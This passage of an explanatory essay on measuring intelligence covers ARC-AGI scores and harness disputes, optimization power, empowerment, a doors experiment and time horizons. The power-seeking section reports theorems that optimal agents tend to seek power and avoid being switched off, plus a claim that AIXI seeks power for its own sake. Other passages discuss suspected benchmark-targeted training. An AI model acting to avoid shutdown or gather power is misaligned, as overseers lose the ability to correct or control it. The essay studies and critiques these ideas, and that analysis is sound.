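The puzzles contain no words or familiar pictures. They assume only knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, such as small numbers, basic geometry and the fact that objects move as wholes. Everyone gets the same few examples, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't solve them in advance.

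The score, however, is just the percentage of puzzles solved. It doesn't account for generalization difficulty or earlier practice, so a program that had trained on a million similar puzzles could get the same score as one that had never seen any. It also doesn't reflect cost-efficiency, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found to differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between systems with similar accuracy.

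Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured generalization difficulty or shown that scores predict anything outside the test. He suggested measuring more directly by letting the test-taker ask for more examples and recording how much feedback it needed before it could solve the puzzle reliably.

Progress was slow at first. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals, and that year's competition winner solved 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude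 Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second by July 2026.

The foundation thinks that some of the progress came from companies training models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, and developers can repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model had therefore probably been trained on a lot of ARC data, although this doesn't establish how much of its score came from that training.

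### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. *Schema* (2026) notes that successive levels combine a game's mechanics into harder puzzles, which tests whether an agent can turn its discoveries into efficient plans.

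For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If a person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and using fewer actions than the person adds only a little to the score. This is closer to Chollet's formula than the percentage of puzzles solved is, because every action used to find out how the game works lowers the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that it would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

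The human figure is roughly the median among the players who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all, and many people would presumably score well below 100%.

Among standard tests for machines, this one comes closest to testing exploration and planning. Unlike someone solving the holiday puzzle in the section on test scores, the player has to act to get information, guess the goal, and decide when to stop exploring and carry out a plan. The games are still much simpler than most real situations. Nothing moves until the player acts, so the player loses nothing by stopping to think, and most games take only a few minutes. Some have an undo button, and the people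 in the foundation's tests could restart a level at any time. A bad move therefore usually wastes actions without removing later options, which makes keeping options open less valuable than it is in chess.

The program StochasticGoose won a 2025 preview contest without understanding the games, scoring 12.58% on three hidden ones. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used these predictions to guide its search. The foundation describes this method as exploring as widely as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. The method is a little like seeking empowerment, which also counts only actions whose effects the agent can perceive.

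### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the full test came out, no leading language model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's April revision of its report gave it as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder had described the human baseline as the second-best player out of ten, so the higher score may come partly from a more lenient comparison.

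The blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the next results as 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features designed by the model's developer.

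OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories. Its overall score with these settings was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

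| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### The model or the harness

Astra's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the games were the same under both harnesses, so the 37-point gap must come mostly from what the model could remember. The two scores in the bottom row used different amounts of reasoning, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

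TNW's headline is overstated, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar help, so most of the difference between the two models remains when both have a better memory. This comparison is rough because OpenAI ran its own test of Sol. TNW is right to object to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because both the model and the harness differ.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, which is a more serious problem. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it. The researchers had in effect supplied the skill from their own prior knowledge, and it didn't transfer to the other game.

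Chollet makes the same distinction. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to all of a company's customers. This fits his definition, since a better general memory gives a system no knowledge of a particular game. The Standard harness seems a bit like making a person play while forgetting everything they haven't written down. ARC Prize still reports Standard scores because they allow fair comparisons between companies and because the organization believes a future AGI should succeed even under these conditions.

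A score from either harness depends on both the model and the harness. Researchers who measure empowerment have to decide whether the body is part of the agent or part of its situation, and those who interpret an ARC score have to make the same decision about memory. Memory is part of the agent if they want to know what a customer's system can do. To compare the models themselves, they have to keep the harness the same.

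Results that companies report themselves need more caution. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 got this score in the company's own harness. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying people's moves, so a high score on those games is not evidence of learning.

### Has Astra shown intelligence in Chollet's sense?

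ARC Prize regards the result as a major advance, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling it "a meaningful step change". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. Once a leading model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could win. Astra also wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

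ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, written before Astra's result, warns more broadly that tests of this family may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 widened the class but still consists of small games on coloured grids.

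Other critics suspect that companies have trained their models for the test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many similar games might also improve reasoning.

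Under Chollet's formula, such training would raise the model's priors and lower the generalization difficulty, so the same score would indicate much less intelligence. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones, which prevents models from succeeding by memorising the public games but offers less protection against practice on thousands of invented ones. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions only from the first move of a game, so the score doesn't account for what a model learned in training or for its human players' decades of experience. The score also excludes computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

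Astra's scores are therefore strong evidence that it can explore and plan in unfamiliar games of this kind, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it acquires skill in general. In 2019, Chollet proposed a test that would address part of this problem. Researchers would test an AI trained on one game, such as Dota 2, on related games its developers hadn't known about, and measure how much practice it needed to reach a set level of skill. For Astra, they could invent a new kind of game after its training had ended and compare Astra's progress with that of people who had never played anything similar.

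## Keeping options open compared with reaching goals

Universal intelligence and the ARC tests score an agent on what it achieves, whereas empowerment and causal path entropy measure what could still happen. The two approaches can look like opposites. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, treats intelligence as one kind of optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", while Wissner-Gross treats it as keeping many possible futures open.

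Yudkowsky got the idea while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that limited which outcomes could occur. Neither that effect nor natural selection has a mind, but both resemble human intelligence in producing outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely. He prefers "squeezing the future" to "achieving goals" because "goal" suggests someone who wants something.

### Optimization power

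Yudkowsky turned the idea into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome without any optimization. If the baseline makes all outcomes equally likely, the optimization power of reaching outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

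Suppose an agent can open just one of 1,024 boxes, each with a different prize, and knows what is in all of them. It can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, so it has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment. If it opens the box it likes best, only 1 of the 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the one it gets, so it exerts 10 bits of optimization power. It exerts 6 bits if it opens the 16th best box and 0 if it opens the worst. Empowerment measures the options the agent has before it chooses, and optimization power measures how well it uses them.

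| How the agent chooses | Empowerment | Entropy of the outcome | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best box | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| At random | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1.4 bits on average |
| Always the worst box | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent can squeeze the future into a few outcomes and still have a lot of empowerment. If an agent always opens the best box, anyone who knows its preferences can predict exactly which box it will open, but until it chooses, it could open any other. Squeezing the future does conflict with measures that reward varied behaviour, such as the maximum occupancy principle.

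The two figures of 10 bits match only if the agent has perfect control, can tell all the prizes apart and likes no two of them equally, and if the baseline is a random pick from the same boxes. If the agent liked 512 of the prizes equally and better than the rest, it could exert at most 1 bit of optimization power. It would also exert only 1 bit by opening the best box if that box had a 50% chance of being opened anyway. Optimization power can also be higher than empowerment. If the baseline is a random pick from about a million outcomes (2²⁰) and the agent can reach only 1,024 of them, including the best, it can exert 20 bits of optimization power with 10 bits of empowerment.

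The measure also requires knowing the agent's preferences. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, and would count as 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to something only if doing so helps us predict what it will do next. This also guards against mistaking luck for optimization, since a random chooser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the best box and scoring the full 10 bits.

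Because the formula uses only the ranking, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to come up with than a human's but only slightly better, and that nobody would need to fear such an AI. The formula also ignores how hard the search was. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a landscape with a single hill to one with many. Always walking uphill leads to the highest point in the first but can end on a minor peak in the second, yet reaching the top could take the same number of bits in both. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target.

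Another commenter asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. A billionaire who can buy any of 1,024 houses can exert up to 10 bits of optimization power, while an equally shrewd person who can afford only two of them must choose between those two. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence isn't just a number of bits in one domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition takes into account the resources used in the search and the range of problems, which brings it closer to the definitions of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter.

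### Why agents with goals keep options open

Money helps a person open a bakery, write a novel or look after a sick parent, so people with very different goals have a reason to want it. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents would tend to seek resources and avoid destruction for the same reason, whatever they ultimately wanted. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim. (Alexander Turner, the lead author, is not the Turner who modelled flocks.)

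Suppose an agent reaches a fork. Going left leads to one end state, where it will stay forever. Going right lets it choose among three other end states. Each end state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is the better choice three times in four, whatever the distribution.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. If the rewards are 9, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 9 is on the left in six of these and on the right in 18, so right is again better three times in four. The general proof pairs each assignment that favours left with one that favours right. If left is better, swapping its reward with that of a chosen end state on the right makes right better. Using the same chosen end state each time gives every assignment that favours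 left its own partner, so those assignments can never be in the majority. "Most" in the theorem means only this, and the figure of three in four comes from counting the end states in this example.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. For most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an ideal player would avoid dying immediately, even though most of these rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score. The same reasoning suggests that an ideal agent would usually avoid being switched off.

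The theorem requires a world with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and an agent whose policy maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. The larger set of long-run outcomes must also contain a copy of the smaller one, as the three end states on the right contain a copy of the one on the left. Neither set may share states with the agent's other worthwhile long-run outcomes. Another result by Turner and colleagues holds for any discount factor, but it requires the two branches to match more closely, step by step.

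An agent gains nothing from keeping an option it already knows it won't want, so optimal agents don't always take the route with more options, either. Suppose one road leads directly to two villages, and another leads to a third village and, by a longer way, to the same two. The second road leaves more options open, but if each village is equally likely to be the best destination, a traveller who cares at all about arriving early should take the first road two times in three. Turner and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that seeking power can be a detour.

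They also warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, because most real tasks are only partly observable and trained agents are rarely optimal. Counting reward assignments also doesn't show which rewards an AI is likely to have, since designers try to choose good ones. Turner has since come to think that focusing on optimal policies is misleading when considering AI safety.

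Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule retargetable if changing a parameter can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their example rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six numbers. Retargetable rules lead to the larger set of outcomes for most parameter values, while a rule that always chooses A does not.

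This wider result complicates defining intelligence by keeping options open. The rule with six settings ignores what A and B are, and Turner and Tadepalli show that even a rule that chooses at random is retargetable. If agents following such rules also tend to end up where more options remain, then ending up there is weak evidence of intelligence.

### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the agent with the highest universal intelligence also maximises a form of empowerment. If so, keeping options open would be part of ideal goal-seeking and not just a common means to it.

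Hayashi and Takahashi work with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. It keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that predict its behaviour well. They add a divergence term, D, that measures how far this mixture is from the optimal policy. D is 0 when the two policies choose actions in the same way and grows as they differ.

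Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that can't exceed the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the equation

variational empowerment = I − D,

where I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows. They argue that as Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to 0 and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that AIXI seeks power partly for its own sake, in addition to using it to get rewards.

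The equation supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose Self-AIXI is in a prison cell where I is 2 bits, and D is 1.5 bits at first. Its variational empowerment is then 0.5 bits. Once it has learned the optimal policy, D is 0 and variational empowerment is 2 bits. The estimate now equals I, which is still 2 bits, and the agent is still in the cell, with no more control over its future than the cell allows. A proof that AIXI maximises empowerment in the usual sense would have to show that it moves to states where I is higher.

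Other steps are also doubtful. Earlier work showed that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much as AIXI, but two policies can earn the same reward while choosing different actions, so D need not fall to 0. The derivation also takes the agent's actions from the optimal policy, whereas empowerment requires the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. If the optimal policy always takes a single best action, the actions carry 0 bits of information.

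Hayashi and Takahashi give an example in which the two aims differ. An agent chooses between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little, and both give the same short-term reward. They say that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer more control. AIXI would also prefer more control if it expected that to bring more reward later. But if both regions gave the same reward forever, AIXI would have no reason to choose the one with more options, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it maximises empowerment.

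Their paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that it assumes unlimited computing power and an environment the agent already considers possible. It offers a new way to read one term in a learning rule, and it may help researchers design agents that explore better.

### Where the two part

Klyubin and colleagues used Othello as one example of why options are valuable. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. A player with few legal moves may have to give the opponent a corner, where a disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game.

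But the game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Even a player who wins early by turning over all of the opponent's discs has no moves left, because there is nothing more to trap. Suppose that near the end one move finishes the game with a win by 33 discs to 31, while another leaves the player two more moves but leads to a loss. A player who maximised available moves would choose the second move and lose. Looking further ahead and counting the different final positions wouldn't help, unless the count distinguished wins from losses.

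In Othello, options run out as the game ends, but sometimes an agent does better by giving up options early. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if both go straight, each loses 10. If one driver locks the steering wheel so that the car can only go straight, and the other sees this, the other will swerve, because swerving loses 1 point and going straight loses 10. The driver with the locked wheel gains 1 point by giving up 1 bit of choice.

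This is risky because it fails if the other driver didn't notice or has also locked the wheel. Being able to lock the wheel is itself an option, as supporters of option-based accounts could say, but the driver benefits from it only by using it, which removes the other options. Less dramatic commitments also work this way. A tenant who signs a five-year lease may get a lower rent because the landlord knows the tenant can't leave.

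An agent that never gives up any options does worst. If the agent with 1,024 boxes never opens one, it keeps its 10 bits and gets no prize. Yudkowsky later concluded that an AI goal system he designed in 1997 would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, including "computers without programs to run". The system could have used these tools for almost anything but would have done nothing that anyone wanted.

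### Paying to keep doors open

People also sometimes keep options open even when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this with a computer game. Players saw three doors and had a fixed number of clicks. Clicking a door took them into its room, and each click inside a room paid a small random amount of money. Changing rooms used a click without paying anything.

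All the doors stayed available for some players, but for others, each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width. A door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good, but one click on it before then restored its full size.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click. Players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. The best strategy was to pick one room and stay there. Players with disappearing doors earned 14% less than this strategy would have paid, and the others earned 8% less.

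But the players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, so visiting all of them could have been a sensible way to find out. Shin and Ariely accept that these losses alone don't show irrational behaviour. In a second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, some players practised first and others were told that all the rooms had the same average. Players with this information changed rooms less overall, but the threat of disappearance had about the same effect on them. When doors could disappear, players kept returning to the room they gave up first until click 27 on average, compared with click 10 when doors couldn't disappear. They were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, which used three clicks and taught them very little.

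Making the cost of changing rooms more obvious didn't remove the effect. In a group of 86 people who had practised for 100 clicks, some also paid 3 cents each time they changed rooms. Across those who paid and those who didn't, players changed rooms 13.3 times on average when doors could disappear and 5.4 times when they couldn't.

These results might suggest that people value flexibility for its own sake. The fourth experiment tested this with 91 people and rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average. Some players could bring back a door that had disappeared, for 0, 6 or 30 cents.

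| Doors | Average number of room changes |
|---|---|
| Always available | 6.1 |
| Could disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Could disappear, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Could disappear, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Could disappear, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

Players who can reopen vanished doors for free have the same options as players whose doors never vanish. The first group still changed rooms significantly more often than the second, which suggests that they disliked seeing a door vanish. Shin and Ariely conclude that loss aversion explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility. However, players who could reopen doors for free changed rooms somewhat less than those who lost them for good, and with only about 18 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that flexibility mattered a little.

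The game shows that counting options can favor the worse strategy. A player who keeps all three doors available has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of control over which room to be in next. A player who settles in one room and lets the other doors vanish has 0 bits but usually earns more money.

### Including the cost

A defender of option-based measures could reply that this is the wrong way to count options. Money can buy things outside the laboratory, so a player who wastes clicks on doors also gives up options. On this view, someone who counted all the futures that the earnings make possible would stay in one room, and Shin and Ariely's players miscounted their options.

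The reply is reasonable, but it requires some way to compare the value of a door with 3 cents, and counting futures doesn't provide one. If the experimenters replaced the three rooms with 300 equally good ones of different colours, players would have 8.2 bits of control over where to go next but would be no better off. One could treat equally good rooms as a single option, but judging which rooms are equally good already depends on what the player wants.

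Turner and colleagues developed a measure that does include what agents want. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and calculate it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which represents one possible goal, and V(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s with discount factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer control it. E is the average over many possible goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, a state that leads to only one end state has a POWER of 1/2. With a choice of two end states this rises to 2/3, and with three to 3/4, so each further option adds less. If all the end states have the same reward under every goal,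 adding more of them does not increase POWER, which is the right result for the 300 rooms.

POWER also accounts for rewards along the way, which empowerment can miss. Suppose one restaurant lets a guest choose soup or salad for lunch and, separately, fish or pasta for dinner. In another, soup always comes with fish, and salad with pasta. If the guest's sensors register only the current meal, empowerment is 1 bit for lunch and 1 bit for dinner in both restaurants. But a guest who wants soup and pasta can have both only in the first. Turner and colleagues note that one could fix empowerment by measuring control over the whole path instead of only its last state.

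By this stage the option-based account has largely become a theory of goals. Someone has to decide which goals to average over, and that decision can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. With a single goal, POWER is just the ability to achieve that goal. Keeping options open has a role separate from reaching goals only when the agent doesn't yet know which of several goals it will have. A student who may become a programmer or a poet has a good reason to take classes in both subjects, but less reason as she finds out which she prefers.

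Like empowerment, POWER measures the situation, because it assumes the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. For example, one policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal instead of the best one.

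In one of their examples, a state leads to two end states, and half of the available actions lead to each. Another state leads to three end states, but two of them require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The second state has more POWER, but an agent that is still learning would almost certainly find only one of its end states, so in practice the first state gives the agent more options. As the agent learns more about the world and improves its policies, its score on the second version rises, even if its situation stays the same.

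This second version would be a fairly plausible measure of ability if researchers compared agents with the same starting situation and goals. It would also closely resemble universal intelligence restricted to one world, since it averages an agent's performance across many goals. It would give no credit for options the agent never used. If the goal were to earn money in the doors game, a player who kept all three rooms available until the last click would score lower than one who picked a good room and stayed there.

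## Choosing the time horizon

The players in the doors game knew how many clicks they had, so they knew how far ahead to look. Most agents have no such number, so anyone who wants to count their options has to choose how far ahead to look. That choice can change which of two situations looks better.

### A room and a corridor

Suppose an agent stands in the centre of a closed room of 3 by 3 cells. At each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, so it can reach 5 cells in one step and all 9 in two. Its empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can choose to end in. Looking more than two steps ahead adds no cells, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits at every horizon of two steps or more.

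A second agent stands at the closed end of a corridor five cells long and one cell wide. The corridor opens into the middle of one side of a large hall. Inside the corridor, each extra step adds one cell to the number the agent can reach. In the hall it can move in more directions, so for n ≥ 4 it can reach 5 + (n − 4)² cells in n steps.

| Steps | Centre of the room | End of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
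| 1 | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 2 cells (1 bit) |
| 2 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 3 cells (1.58 bits) |
| 5 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 6 cells (2.58 bits) |
| 6 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 9 cells (3.17 bits) |
| 7 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 14 cells (3.81 bits) |
| 10 | 9 cells (3.17 bits) | 41 cells (5.36 bits) |

The room ranks higher for horizons of up to 5 steps, the two tie at 6, and the corridor ranks higher from 7. The agents and places are the same in every row. Which row matters depends on what the agent will need. An agent that has to dodge a falling rock within two steps is better off in the room, while one that has ten steps to find food is probably better off in the corridor.

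Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as independent of any task, apart from "minor niche-dependent parameters". But the time horizon is not a minor parameter, because changing it can reverse the ranking. They also want empowerment to be local, so that an agent can compute it without knowing the whole system. That is easy at 2 steps, but at 10 steps the agent in the corridor needs to know about a hall it may never have seen.

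A short horizon can also miss options that don't exist yet. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of a cook who has only milk, flour and heat. At first the cook can make flat dough, heated milk and a simple paste. The dough can then become bread or noodles, and the bread can be used to make something else. Someone who counted only one step ahead would find three products and no reason to prefer this kitchen to one with three ready meals.

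### Looking too far ahead

Very long horizons have the opposite problem. In a 10 by 10 grid with the same moves, an agent near the centre has 1.1 bits more two-step empowerment than an agent in a corner. In ten steps, the agent near the centre can reach all 100 cells and the agent in the corner can reach 64, so the difference is only 0.64 bits. In eighteen steps, an agent can reach every cell from any starting point. Empowerment is then 6.64 bits everywhere, so an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to move.

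Differences that the agent can't undo would remain at long horizons. Suppose one cell of the grid has a one-way door into a cupboard of 4 cells. At a long enough horizon, an agent in the grid can reach 104 cells (6.70 bits), while an agent in the cupboard can reach only 4 (2 bits). So a long horizon could help an agent avoid traps, but it wouldn't help the agent choose between places it can freely leave.

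Counting whole paths instead of end states, as Mann and Garnett do, avoids this saturation. Over 100 steps, an agent near the centre of the grid has about 228 bits of possible paths and an agent in the corner has about 224. The difference of 3.6 bits would be the same over 1,000 steps, because it comes from the routes that the walls block early on, before the agent in the corner has had time to move away. Extending the horizon therefore increases the total but adds no information about which place is better.

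### The swing of the pole

One proposed remedy is to base the horizon on the system's dynamics. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation of the cart and pole, the horizon τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. For a weight on a light rod one metre long, that time is about 1.2 seconds. Over a horizon of a tenth of a second, a hanging pole barely moves whatever the cart does, so the calculation includes no futures in which the pole is upright.

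Their condition gives a minimum for τ but no maximum. It also doesn't answer Kappen's objection to the formula, because if the path entropy doesn't depend on the starting state, that is true at every horizon.

The rule doesn't work for the grid either. The grid's natural time scale is the 18 steps it takes to cross from corner to corner, and empowerment is informative only at shorter horizons. A researcher who followed the rule that works for the pole would choose a horizon at which every cell scores the same. Many systems also have several time scales. A person keeps their balance over about a second, plans meals over a day and builds a career over decades. The dynamics alone don't determine which of these time scales a measure of intelligence should use.

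### Discounting and averaging

With a fixed horizon of 10 steps, an agent ignores a trap that closes at step 11. A discount factor avoids this cutoff by gradually reducing the weight of later events. At a factor of 0.9, 2 units of reward after 10 steps are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.70, now, so the agent prefers 1 unit at once. At 0.99 they are worth 1.81, so the agent waits. The preference switches at a factor of about 0.933. Even at 0.99, the agent would take the 1 unit if the 2 units came after 100 steps, because they would then be worth only 0.73.

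So discounting replaces the choice of a horizon with the choice of a discount factor. Suppose we average the empowerment of the room and of the corridor over every horizon, giving each successive horizon 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The room scores higher, with 3.0 bits to the corridor's 2.8. At a factor of 0.9, the corridor scores higher, with 4.4 bits to the room's 3.1, provided the hall is very large. This is roughly what we would expect from the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 steps at 0.8 and 10 steps at 0.9, because the ranking in the table reverses between those two rows.

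Giving all horizons equal weight doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the longest one. The room's average is 0.21 bits higher than the corridor's over horizons of 1 to 9 steps, but extending the range to 10 steps makes the corridor's average 0.03 bits higher.

Reporting the whole curve of reachable cells against horizon is safer than reporting a single point. On the 10 by 10 grid, an agent near the centre can reach more cells than an agent in the corner at every horizon up to 17 steps, and equally many after that, so the centre offers at least as many options whatever the horizon. The curves for the room and the corridor cross, so which offers more options depends on the horizon, and choosing between them requires saying what the options are for.

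### Leaving patience to the environments

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1 instead of using a fixed discount factor, so each environment can have its own time preference. One environment might give a reward of 1/2 for pressing the right button at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. An agent that presses the wrong button for the first three steps can then get at most 1/8 in total, so speed matters a great deal. Another environment might give no reward until step 1,000, and then give 1 if the agent made a good choice at the start.

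If an environment gives rewards for 500 steps, the quick agent from the opening section beats the explorer by about 450 to 436 (before we scale the rewards down to keep the total below 1). If it gives rewards for 5,000 steps, the explorer wins by about 4,936 to 4,500. A test that includes both environments doesn't have to assume that either agent's degree of patience is the right one.

But combining the environments into a single score still requires weighting them, and the weights determine how much each horizon counts. Universal intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so the weights don't fall steadily as the delay grows. A program can specify a delay of a million steps very briefly, while a delay of 837,461 steps may take up to about 20 bits. The longer delay could therefore count for more, although it is hard to see why a measure of intelligence should favor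 round numbers.

Anyone who runs a test must also choose a horizon. Legg and Veness had to limit the length of their trials, and their most sophisticated agent lost its lead when they shortened them.

### As far as the agent can predict

Another remedy is to look only as far ahead as prediction and computing power allow. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, argues that uncertainty grows exponentially or faster as a plan reaches further into the future. The number of action sequences to compare also grows exponentially.

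Suppose an agent's model of the world has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and a single error spoils the rest of the forecast. The whole forecast is then more likely right than wrong for up to 13 steps. If the chance is 99%, this rises to 68 steps. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make an agent's useful horizon much longer.

This is sensible advice for an agent making a plan, since there is little point in planning around events it can't predict. Following it also makes the score depend on the agent's skill. At the end of the corridor, an agent that can look 2 steps ahead would score 1.58 bits, and one that can look 10 steps ahead would score 5.36. They are in the same place, so the difference reflects their foresight. But in the closed room both would score 3.17 bits, despite their different foresight.

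If agents differ in how far they can see or act, measuring that distance directly seems simpler. One proposal from biology and another from the testing of AI systems do something like this.

### The cognitive light cone

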